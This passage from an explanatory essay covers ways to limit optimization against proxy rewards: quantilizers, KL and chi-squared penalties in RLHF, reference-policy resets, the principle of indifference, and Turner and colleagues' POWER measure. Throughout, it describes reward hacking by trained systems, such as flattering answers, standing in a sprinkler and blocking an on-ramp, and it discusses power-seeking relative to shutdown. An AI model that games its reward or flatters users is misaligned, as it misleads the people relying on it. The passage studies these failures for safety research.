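The guarantee weakens if the designer may also have left out something good. Suppose ordinary demonstrations earn a bonus of up to 2 points that the explicit reward ignores. The best tenth could then lose 28 points each while the overall average stays at −1, because 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 28 = −1. The guarantee for q = 0.1 falls from 70 to 52. If the bonus has no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, but imitation still does.

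A small average loss means that the demonstrators seldom make the mistakes that the designer forgot to penalize. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that a teacher may overlook some possible failures but shouldn't overlook the ones they often commit themselves. But people do overlook their own habits. Suppose a company rewards sales and forgets to penalize lying. If its salespeople lie in one call out of a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 lies in at most one out of a hundred. If they lie in one call out of five, the limit is 200%, so the quantilizer could lie in every call.

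The guarantee also covers only the choice that the agent quantilizes. Suppose traders buy more of a certain stock on one day in ten, independently of what they did before, and a crash follows if somebody buys it six days in a row. Over six days, the traders cause a crash with probability one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses afresh every morning with q = 0.1 buys the stock every day if buying looks most profitable, so it causes a crash for certain, because the daily factors of 10 multiply to a million over six days. If the agent instead chose once among complete six-day plans with q = 0.1, the probability of a crash would be at most 1 in 100,000. The designer would then need a base distribution over complete plans, and the agent could apply only 3.3 bits of selection over the six days instead of 19.9.

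A larger, safer q also limits what the system can achieve. If only one human plan in a billion would cure some disease, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find the cure reliably, and its expected harm may then be a billion times that of the human policy.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In one, the goal was for a one-legged robot to hop forward without falling, but the explicit reward was how far it leaned forward. A reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. A quantilizer trained on the best 1% of 3,835 demonstrations did much better than that agent and clearly better than a model that imitated all the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game, the quantilizers also beat the reinforcement learning agent but did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The guarantee applied only to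 pinball. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that copied a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the mathematical definition.

### The KL penalty for language models

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy reward. If the language model pursues nothing else, it eventually writes nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty and maximize

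expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where the reference policy is usually the language model as it was before this stage of training, and the KL divergence uses natural logarithms. For a given prompt, the policy that maximizes this has an exact formula. If ref(y) is the reference probability of response y and r(y) is its reward, then

π(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can put the formula back into the objective, which becomes β·ln Z − β·KL(policy ‖ π). The first term is a constant, and the second is highest when the policy equals π. This is the same reweighting as in the example of an optimizer from Cross and colleagues, with 1/β as the optimizing power.

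| Response | Reference | Reward | Trained, β = 2 | Trained, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90% | 0 | 76.9% | 34.2% |
| Detailed answer | 9% | 1 | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| Flattering answer | 1% | 5 | 10.4% | 56.5% |

If the high score for flattery is an error in the reward model, halving β has made the damage more than five times as common. The trained model still never gives a response that the reference policy never gives, whatever its reward. But unlike a quantilizer, the penalty sets no upper limit on how much more likely a response can become. Suppose β is 1 and a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million has a reward of 20, while all others have a reward of 0. The trained model then gives that response 99.8% of the time.

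### When a small divergence doesn't protect

In that example the KL divergence is large, nearly 20 bits, so a developer would notice it. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a policy can also exploit errors in the reward while its KL divergence stays tiny. This happens when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

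Suppose the reward model's error is above x points for a share 1/x³ of the reference policy's responses, for any x above 1. Errors above 10,000 points then occur in one response in a trillion, and they average 15,000 points. A policy that behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of these responses gains about 150 points of average proxy reward, but its KL divergence is at most 0.01 × log₂(10¹²), or 0.4 bits. A policy that instead picks responses with errors above a million points, but only 0.1% of the time, gains about 1,500 points for at most 0.06 bits. The proxy reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero, and the true reward needn't improve at all. The exact formula fails here because Z is infinite.

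This isn't possible with light-tailed errors. If the share of responses with an error above x halved each time x rose by one point, the worst response in a trillion would have an error of about 40. Picking such responses 1% of the time would again move the policy 0.4 bits from the reference, but would gain only 0.4 points.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso also examined existing reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails. Their theorem is therefore mainly a warning about other sources of reward, since heavy-tailed quantities are common.

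### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy earns a high proxy reward and a low true reward, but the term is hard to define exactly. An agent trained to maximize the negative of the true reward would do terribly, yet nobody would call this reward hacking, because the negative was never a reasonable proxy. An exact definition has to specify which proxies are reasonable and how low the true reward must be.

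*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a reference policy to define both proxy rewards and reward hacking. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

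One of their examples is a simulated highway where an AI system controls a few of the cars. The true reward is high when commutes are short, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. But a system that maximizes average speed parks a car on the on-ramp, which keeps traffic on the highway moving freely but prevents the cars behind the parked one from ever reaching their destinations.

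Human drivers almost never do this, which suggests penalizing situations that are rare under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference between two policies by the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²) of their occupancy measures. An occupancy measure gives the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state-action pair. χ² is the ratio of the new policy's share to the reference policy's share, averaged under the new policy, minus 1. For a quantilizer with q = 1/1024, χ² is 1,023, while the KL divergence is 10 bits. For the policy above that gained 1,500 points from errors over a million, χ² is about a trillion, while the KL divergence is 0.06 bits.

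The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least 1.25 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.375. If the policy moves further from the reference, to a χ² of 4, and the proxy gain rises only to 1.1, the lower bound falls to −0.125 and the policy may be worse than the reference.

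The proof considers the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which in these units has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r² under the reference policy. Moving to another policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of its variance and χ², so at most √((1 − r²)·χ²) of the proxy gain is spurious. This suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a proxy that correlates more strongly with the true reward needs a weaker penalty.

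The theorem protects against loss but doesn't guarantee an improvement over the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy is better than the reference by both the true reward and the proxy, but no policy has a lower limit on improvement above zero. In these cases, the method can guarantee only that the result is as good as the reference policy.

### Why similar actions aren't enough

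The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities in each state but doesn't account for where the actions lead. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that leaves it in a bad state forever, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between them is less than 0.006 bits per step. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time spent in the bad state rises from 50% to 66%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost every penalty on action probabilities, no scaling of the penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

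The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response to a prompt, because the response is the whole episode. They can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried both approaches in five environments, each with its own proxy and reference policy:

- On the highway, the reference policy imitated a standard model of human driving.
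- In glucose control, the system gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes. The true reward is their health and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. The reference policy imitated a conventional controller that the simulator's designers had tuned.
- In a pandemic simulation, the system sets the level of lockdown and the proxy omits the political cost. The reference policy imitated a mixture of real government strategies and hand-written ones.
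- For a language model, the proxy was a small reward model and a much larger one stood in for the true reward. The reference policy was the model before reinforcement learning.
- In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered. The reference policy had learned from the true reward and took a random action 10% of the time.

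The table gives the median true reward over five runs. For each penalty, the researchers kept the weight with the best true reward.

| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
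| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the system hacked its reward in every environment. The penalties differed most clearly in the glucose environment, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost the same as the reference policy action by action but lets the patient's glucose drift far out of the healthy range. The KL penalty on actions did no better than the reference policy, while the χ² penalty on occupancy closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward.

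For the language model, the two medians are close, but the KL penalty was less reliable. In its worst run of five, an outside AI judge preferred the trained model's responses over the reference model's only 12% of the time, compared with 52% in the worst run with the χ² penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the larger reward model could also be hacked, so they didn't train the language model on it. The "true" reward in that row is therefore only a better proxy.

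As in Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, using the true reward to tune the penalties' weight makes them look better than they are. The weight matters a lot. In glucose control, the strongest χ² penalty scored −113.3 thousand, well below the reference policy, although by the theorem an exact optimum with a weight that high can't be worse than the reference. The gap is probably because the training method only estimates the divergence, using a second neural network.

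### Choosing another reference policy

The definition of reward hacking includes a reference policy, so changing that policy can change whether a system counts as reward hacking. Suppose someone optimizes a glucose controller using the cost of insulin as the proxy, and it reaches a true reward of −60 thousand. That is an improvement on ordinary care, since the conventional controller reaches −72.6 thousand. But if the hospital already uses the controller from the table that reaches −47.6 thousand, and the proxy still correlates with health under that controller, the new controller is reward hacking.

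The reference policy also determines whether a reward function counts as a proxy in the first place. Suppose the highway can be in one of three conditions: clear (speed 60, true reward 10), jammed (speed 20, true reward 0), or with a blocked on-ramp (speed 70, true reward −50). Let the clear and jammed conditions be equally common and vary how often the reference policy blocks the ramp:

| Share of time with the ramp blocked | Correlation of speed and true reward | χ² of always blocking the ramp |
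|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |
| 2% | 0.35 | 49 |
| 20% | −0.38 | 4 |

With the first reference policy, speed seems to be a perfect proxy, and any blocking of the ramp is ruled out because it makes the divergence infinite. With the second, speed is a weak proxy, and always blocking the ramp is reward hacking. With the third, speed isn't a proxy at all, so a system that blocks the ramp all day isn't reward hacking under the definition. A developer could avoid the label by choosing a bad enough reference policy. But anyone who computed the correlation from the third policy's driving would learn that speed is the wrong thing to reward.

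A better reference policy makes the guarantee more valuable, because a system that does no worse than a nearly optimal policy is itself nearly optimal. Staying close to a poor reference policy limits how much the system can improve. In the pandemic simulation, training with the χ² penalty on occupancy closed only 11% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

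### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers change the reference policy during training. With *reference resets*, the current model becomes the new reference policy every few hundred steps, and the KL penalty then applies to the distance from there. If each round of training reaches its exact optimum, the first round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and so on. After k rounds the policy is

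π(y) ∝ ref(y) · exp(k·r(y)/β)

which is what a single round with the weight β/k would produce. In theory, then, resets are just a slow way to weaken the penalty.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resetting the reference policy does more in practice than lower β. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the true reward. They compared a run with resets and a β of 0.3 to a run with no resets and a β of 0.06. The two should match after five resets. At that point the proxy rewards were roughly similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. No fixed β did as well. Lowering β in steps while keeping the original reference policy helped, but less than resets did.

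In the same experiments, the larger reward model compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. The table shows how often it preferred the model's:

| Model | Fixed reference policy | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes, which the formula for the optimum leaves out. Late in each round, after the reward has stopped rising, the model settles into a region where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. They found that the reward model is more accurate there, so the next round starts from a better place. But on a second task, following general instructions, resets beat the fixed reference policy at one model size and lost at two.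 A method that penalizes steep regions directly, without a reference policy, beat both at all three sizes.

Some developers had already stopped using the reference policy for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped the KL penalty in 2025, while the Kimi K2 team kept it.

Resets also make the reported divergence misleading. Suppose the original model flatters its users in 1% of responses, and flattery earns β more points than other responses do. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by e, so its share rises from 1% to 35.5% after four rounds and 60% after five. The final model is only 0.18 bits from its latest reference policy, but 3.0 bits from the original. A developer who wants to know how much training changed the model needs to keep the original and measure from it.

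### Several reference policies

A developer with several suitable models may want to use more than one as a reference. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives each model a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and lowers the reward by the weighted average of the trained policy's KL divergences from these models. The exact solution has the same form as with a single reference policy, but replaces that policy with the weighted geometric mean of the reference probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. An earlier approximation used a weighted harmonic mean.

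The kind of mean matters when the references disagree. Suppose one model gives a certain response half the time, another gives it once in a thousand times, and the two are weighted equally. The ordinary average is 25%. After rescaling, the geometric mean is 3.1% and the harmonic mean is 0.3%. A response that any of the references never gives is impossible under both the geometric and the harmonic mean, so a single cautious model can rule out a response that all the others allow. It can also rule out a good response that it never learned to give.

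With several references, a system's average divergence from them can be zero only if the references all agree. In the example, if the two responses account for all the probability, the average divergence is at least 0.46 bits, even for a policy that copies the combined reference exactly. An evaluator should subtract this amount before attributing any of the divergence to training, because it comes only from differences among the references.

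## The principle of indifference and the uniform distribution

To use a reference policy, an evaluator needs some record of how people or systems usually behave. Without one, the obvious fallback is a *uniform* default distribution, which makes every possible outcome equally likely. This follows the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that no evidence distinguishes. The principle is less neutral than it seems, because it can give different answers to the same question depending on how the evaluator describes the outcomes.

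### Laplace's rule and Keynes's restriction

In *Essay on probabilities*, Pierre-Simon Laplace reduced problems of chance to counting "equally possible" cases, meaning cases about which we are equally undecided. The probability of an event is the number of cases in which it happens divided by the total number of cases. In Laplace's example, two throws of a thin coin with two perfectly similar faces can turn out in four equally possible ways. Three of these include at least one head, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4.

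This example contains two different reasons for equal probabilities, which are that the person is undecided and that the coin's faces are similar. The first depends only on what the person knows, so it applies equally to a bent coin if the person knows nothing about it.

The principle is appealing because it seems to follow from ignorance alone. If a person can't tell n outcomes apart, swapping their labels doesn't change the problem, so it shouldn't change the probabilities either. This is only possible if each outcome has probability 1/n. A uniform default also saves work because the evaluator needs no data about the world without the agent. In addition, two evaluators with the same list of outcomes get the same score.

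As van Fraassen recounts in *Indifference*, Daniel Bernoulli noted in the 1730s that the orbits of the six known planets all lay within 7.5° of the sun's equator. Treating every angle up to 90° as equally likely, he put the chance of this at (1/12)⁶, or about one in 3 million. Buffon compared five of the orbits with the sixth, allowed angles up to 180°, and got (1/24)⁵, or about one in 8 million. If a flat solar system had been the goal, these probabilities would correspond to 21.5 and 22.9 bits of optimization. Both men concluded only that the planets had a common origin. Astronomers now think the planets formed from a rotating disc of gas and dust, and a baseline that included the disc would bring the measured optimization close to zero.

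John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle, restricted it to alternatives that we can't split into further alternatives of the same kind. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, repeats one of Keynes's examples. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we don't know which, so France gets a probability of 1/3. If we merge the other two into "the British Isles", France gets 1/2. We can split "the British Isles" into two countries, so under Keynes's restriction 1/3 is the right answer.

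The restriction helps with some lists of outcomes. An evaluator of the tidying robot might count how many of the eleven objects are in place. There are twelve possible counts, so a fully tidy room would score log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits. But a count of ten covers eleven arrangements and a count of eleven covers only one. Under Keynes's rule, the evaluator would instead use the 2048 arrangements, which gives a score of 11 bits. The rule doesn't justify stopping there, though, since a cup that is out of place might be on the floor or on the sofa.

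A range of a continuous quantity such as length can always be split further, because it contains shorter ranges. One can cut the whole range into small equal pieces and treat those as the alternatives, but then one has to know which quantity the pieces should be equal in.

### The cube factory

In van Fraassen's version of the puzzle, a factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we are asked how likely a cube is to have an edge of at most 1 cm, knowing nothing else about the factory. That probability can serve as the default for measuring optimization. Suppose one process makes only cubes with edges of at most 1 cm, for a customer who finds all such cubes equally good and all others useless. Another process serves a customer who wants edges of at least 1.5 cm.

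| Uniform over | Chance of at most 1 cm | Score | Chance of at least 1.5 cm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length (0 to 2 cm) | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Area of a face (0 to 4 cm²) | 1/4 | 2 bits | 7/16 | 1.2 bits |
| Volume (0 to 8 cm³) | 1/8 | 3 bits | 37/64 | 0.8 bits |

The process that makes large cubes is the stronger optimizer if the baseline is uniform over edge length, but the weaker one if it is uniform over volume. Each row covers exactly the same cubes, so the difference does not come from adding impossible outcomes to the list. The score also has no upper limit. A baseline that is uniform over the tenth power of the edge length gives the first process 10 bits, and higher powers give it more.

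### Bertrand's chords

In the late 1880s, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle in which no description is as obviously natural as length may seem for a cube. He imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and asked how likely a chord drawn at random is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- Fix one end of the chord and choose the other end uniformly along the circumference. A triangle with a corner at the fixed end divides the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side if it ends on the far arc. The probability is 1/3.
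- Choose a radius, choose a point uniformly along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint uniformly over the area of the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls within half a radius of the centre, a region with a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

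Someone who wanted a long chord and got one would score 1.58, 1 or 2 bits.

### The argument against the principle

The case against the principle has three premises. For a person who knows only that the edges are at most 2 cm long, they are:

1. This person has no more reason to expect an edge below 1 cm than one above it. They also have no more reason to expect a volume between 0 and 1 cm³ than one between 1 and 2 cm³, or in any other interval of that size up to 8 cm³.
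2. If a person has no more reason to expect one possibility than another, the two must have equal probability for that person.
3. An edge below 1 cm and a volume below 1 cm³ are the same event, so they have the same probability.

The first two premises give this event a probability of both 1/2 and 1/8, which contradicts the third. The third is hard to deny, so the usual conclusion is that the second, the principle of indifference, is false.

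Bertrand himself judged the chord question to be badly posed. On this view, "at random" could mean several different questions, each with its own answer. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends the principle of indifference along these lines, arguing that it is safe to use if the question is unambiguous and the principle is applied where the randomness enters. For example, the cube's edge length is uniformly distributed if a worker sets it by spinning a dial, but its volume is uniformly distributed if a machine pours a random volume of molten iron.

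Van Fraassen replies that this gives up the principle, which was meant to supply the probabilities that a problem leaves out. If somebody must first tell us which quantity is uniform, the principle doesn't supply them. He seems right that ignorance alone can't be a source of probabilities. The dial and the pouring machine are still good grounds for a uniform default, but using them relies on knowledge of the factory rather than ignorance.

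Another way to save the principle is to weaken it. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference requires only that turning the circle leave the distribution of chords unchanged. All three of Bertrand's methods satisfy this, and so do many others. For any number from 0 to 1, some permitted distribution makes that number the probability of a long chord. This removes the contradiction, but the principle no longer determines a measurement, because a long chord may score any number of bits from 0 upward.

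In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel sees only two ways to resolve the paradox. One is to split Bertrand's question into several precise ones, and the other is to show that it has a unique answer. Shackel rejects the first and finds no reason to expect the second to succeed. The physicist Edwin Jaynes made the best-known attempt at the second.

### Jaynes's well-posed problem

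In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) wanted to keep the principle of indifference, which had helped James Clerk Maxwell predict the viscosity of gases. He agreed that our intuitions about which *events* are equally possible are unreliable, and proposed being indifferent between *problems* instead. Bertrand's question doesn't mention the circle's size or position, so if it has a definite answer, that answer must be the same for a slightly smaller circle or for one slightly to the left.

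Jaynes pictures long straws falling on a floor with a circle of radius R drawn on it. Each straw that crosses the circle marks a chord, whose midpoint lies at some distance r from the centre. Three requirements then narrow down the distribution:

- **Rotation.** The answer can't depend on which way the observer faces, so only the distance r matters, not the direction.
- **Scale.** A straw that crosses a small circle also crosses a larger one around the same centre. If both circles are to have the same distribution, the probability that a midpoint lies within distance r must be (r/R)^q for some positive number q. This already rules out Bertrand's method of fixing one end of the chord, because the midpoints it produces don't follow a formula of this kind.
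- **Translation.** One straw can cross two overlapping circles of the same size, with a different midpoint in each. A set of straws must get the same probability whichever circle we use to describe it, and this is possible only if q is 1.

A chord is longer than the triangle's side if r is less than R/2, which has probability (1/2)^q. Such a chord therefore scores q bits. Jaynes's argument gives q = 1, so the score is 1 bit.

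Jaynes also tested this prediction with a colleague, Charles Tyler. They tossed broom straws from a standing position at a 5-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fitted the predicted distribution. Jaynes explained the fit by arguing that any other distribution would have to differ from one circle to the next, and that people who can't be sure of hitting a circle can't produce one pattern on it and another on a circle beside it. He accepted that a precise enough machine could produce any pattern.

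The same approach works for Buffon's needle, an older puzzle. Someone drops a needle on a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart and asks how likely it is to cross one. If the needle's angle is uniformly distributed, the answer is 1/π, or about 32%. If the distance between the needle's ends, measured at right angles to the lines, is uniformly distributed instead, the answer is 25%. Van Fraassen shows that only the uniform distribution over angles stays the same when the lines are rotated. Repeated experiments agree with 1/π.

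For the cubes, a natural requirement is that the choice of unit shouldn't matter. The distribution that satisfies it is *log-uniform*, which gives equal probability to ranges with equal ratios, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100. The probabilities are then the same whether we use length, area or volume. If edges run from 1 to 3 cm, the chance of an edge below 2 cm is ln 2/ln 3, or 63%. The faces then run from 1 to 9 cm², and the chance of a face below 4 cm² is 2 ln 2/(2 ln 3), also 63%.

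But the log-uniform distribution doesn't work for a range that starts at zero, because the ratios then have no limit. The evaluator has to choose a smallest edge length. If it is 1 mm, a process that keeps edges to at most 1 cm scores 0.38 bits. If it is a thousandth of a millimetre, the same process scores 0.10 bits. The evaluator no longer has to choose between length and volume, but the score now depends on a lower limit that isn't part of the puzzle.

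### When several symmetries fit, or none

Jaynes's three requirements don't specify what stays fixed when the circle moves. In his experiment, the straw stays fixed. Suppose instead that someone throws a dart at the floor and draws the chord that has the dart as its midpoint. If the dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the floor, a quarter of the chords are long, wherever the circle is and whatever its size. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from rotation, scale and translation by varying how one selects the chord. On Drory's account, the straw experiment doesn't independently confirm Jaynes's reasoning, because his mathematics described tossing straws from the start.

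In other problems the symmetries conflict. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, and we want the probability that it is at least half water. The unit of volume is as irrelevant here as it was for the cubes, which suggests a log-uniform distribution but doesn't determine which quantity should have that distribution.

| Log-uniform over | Chance of at least half water | Score for someone who wanted that |
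|---|---|---|
| Amount of water | 27% | 1.9 bits |
| Amount of wine | 73% | 0.4 bits |
| Ratio of wine to water | 50% | 1 bit |

Length and volume gave the same answer because one is a power of the other, and logarithms turn powers into multiplication. Getting from the amount of water to the ratio also requires subtraction, which logarithms don't simplify. Jaynes admitted that he didn't know how to apply his method to this problem. He suggested that it leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy all the resulting requirements.

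The wine problem still has some symmetry. If swapping the words "wine" and "water" leaves the description unchanged, then more water than wine must be as likely as more wine than water, so either outcome scores 1 bit. But the swap doesn't determine the probability of finer outcomes, such as at least twice as much water as wine.

Norton proves that ignorance can impose requirements that no probability distribution meets. If all we know about a quantity x is that it lies between 0 and 1, we could equally well describe it by y = 1 − x or by z = 1 − √(2x − x²). Both also run from 0 to 1, and applying either formula twice gives back x, so neither description has any feature that the original lacks. If we are equally ignorant about all three, then x, y and z must each have the same chance of being below 0.2. But y is below 0.2 when x is above 0.8, and z is below 0.2 when x is above 0.4. The chances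 of x being above 0.8 and above 0.4 are therefore equal, which leaves no probability for the values in between. Using 0.5 instead of 0.2 removes all probability between 0.13 and 0.5. Repeating this with other thresholds leaves no probability anywhere, although the total must be 1.

### Keeping the principle without the probabilities

Some philosophers think that the principle is true and that the argument goes wrong elsewhere. Roger White, whose defence Novack discusses in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, rejects the first premise. In the example there, a factory makes square plates with sides of up to 2 inches. Two possibilities are *tied* when we have no more reason to believe one than the other. The puzzle assumes that a side below 1 inch is tied with a side above 1 inch, and that an area below 1 square inch is tied with an area between 1 and 2 square inches. A side below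 1 inch and an area below 1 square inch are the same event. So if ties carry over from one pair to the next, an area between 1 and 2 square inches is tied with a side above 1 inch, which means an area between 1 and 4 square inches. That can't be right, because the wider range includes the narrower one and more. White concludes that the two pairs were never both tied.

Novack objects that a visitor who knows only the plates' maximum size would then have evidence favouring one possibility with nothing to base it on. Novack accepts the ties but argues that A can tie with B, and B with C, without A tying with C. For example, a witness to a robbery tries to identify the getaway car's colour from a row of a thousand samples, each barely different from the next. The witness has no more reason to choose one sample than its neighbour, but may have a very good reason to prefer the first sample in the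 row to the last.

On Novack's reading, the principle requires only that we not favor either of two tied possibilities. We can comply by suspending judgment, without assigning a probability to either. One example concerns what Bertrand Russell had on the day he turned forty. We can suspend judgment both on the claim that he was in a blue sweater and on the claim that he was in a blue top of any kind, even though the first claim implies the second. Probabilities don't allow this neutrality, because the second claim must get a higher probability than the first if there is a real chance he wore some other blue top.

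Norton also blames the assumption that a probability distribution can represent ignorance. In Norton's theory, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every claim that could be true or false, including "France", "the British Isles" and "Ireland". Merging or splitting alternatives then doesn't change the degree of belief, so no contradiction arises.

These may be good accounts of what a person should believe, but none of them supplies a default distribution. Optimization power is the logarithm of a probability, and Norton's and Novack's ignorant observers don't have one. White's observer may have one, but White's argument shows only that the two sets of ties can't both hold, not whether length or area should be treated as uniform.

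### When a uniform default is defensible

Most justified uses of uniform distributions rely on something other than ignorance. Norton contrasts the principle of indifference with physical symmetry, in which every fact that favours one outcome has a counterpart that favours each of the others. He thinks physical symmetry is the more reliable guide to probability in dice throws. Schwarz says in *Simplicity and indifference* that the hard part of the principle is explaining in what respect alternatives must be similar to deserve equal probability. For a particular device, the relevant similarity can be a physical symmetry.

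A uniform default suits card games because shuffling treats every card alike, however the evaluator describes the hands. A five-card hand from a well-shuffled pack is a royal flush once in 649,740 deals, so a cheat who deals himself one scores 19.3 bits. After a poor shuffle, the chance of a hand depends on the order of the pack beforehand. A uniform default also works when a programmer builds in the randomness. If software places a simulated robot on one of 64 squares uniformly at random, and an idle robot stays where it is, then reaching one particular square scores 6 bits. Tilting the simulated floor would break the symmetry and make the uniform default wrong.

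The uniform defaults for the tidying robot have no comparable support, because no symmetry of the household swaps a tidy room with an untidy one, or a cup in the cupboard with a cup on the floor. The 1 bit for two equally likely outcomes and the 11 bits for 2048 equally likely arrangements both come only from how the possibilities are worded. An evaluator would do better to find out how the room usually looks.

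A symmetry can also turn out not to hold. Van Fraassen warns that choosing a model already means deciding which quantities matter, and that this choice may not match nature. In the cube factory, an evaluator could check by measuring fifty cubes made without the process. About 25 would have edges of at most 1 cm if length were uniformly distributed, and about 6 if volume were.

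## Default distributions over goals

Some measures need a probability distribution over the goals an agent might have, rather than over things that might happen, like the uniform distributions in the cube and chord puzzles. For example, money gives its owner power because it helps with many different goals. To measure that power, an evaluator has to average over goals, and must first decide how much weight to give each one. Researchers face the same choice when they predict which goals a training process will produce, and so do designers when they pick the auxiliary goals for attainable utility preservation.

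### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal in their theory is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. The optimal value V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward that an agent starting in state s can expect if it pursues R. For a distribution D over reward functions and a discount factor γ,

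POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)] over reward functions R drawn from D

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't influence. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose a robot in state A can stay there or move to state B and stay there, while a shut-down robot stays shut down forever. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The shut-down robot gets the reward of a single state, which averages 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. The robot at A settles in whichever of A and B has the higher reward. The chance that both rewards are below x is x², so the higher one averages 2/3, and A has a POWER of 2/3. POWER also depends on how freely the robot can use its options. If the robot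 had to return to A after every visit to B, the POWER of A would be (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or 0.59 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The relative gap between the two states depends on the distribution. If each reward is 1 with probability 1/100 and otherwise 0, A has almost twice the POWER of shutdown (0.0199 against 0.01). If the probability is 99/100, A has only about 1% more (0.9999 against 0.99). A has more POWER in both cases because these distributions treat all the states alike.

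A distribution that favours one state can reverse the ranking. In an extreme example from Turner and colleagues, the only possible reward function gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, so shutdown has the highest possible POWER and A has none. Shutdown also has more POWER than A (0.5 compared with 0.4) under a milder distribution, where the reward for shutdown ranges from 0 to 1 but the rewards for A and B range only from 0 to 0.6.

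### Counting permutations

Turner and colleagues therefore don't defend any single distribution. They start from an arbitrary one and form every version of it in which the states have exchanged their rewards. One state has more POWER than another for "most" distributions if, whatever the starting point, the versions that favour it are at least as numerous as those that favour the other. The milder example has three versions:

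| State with the wider range of rewards | POWER of shutdown | POWER of A |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.56 |

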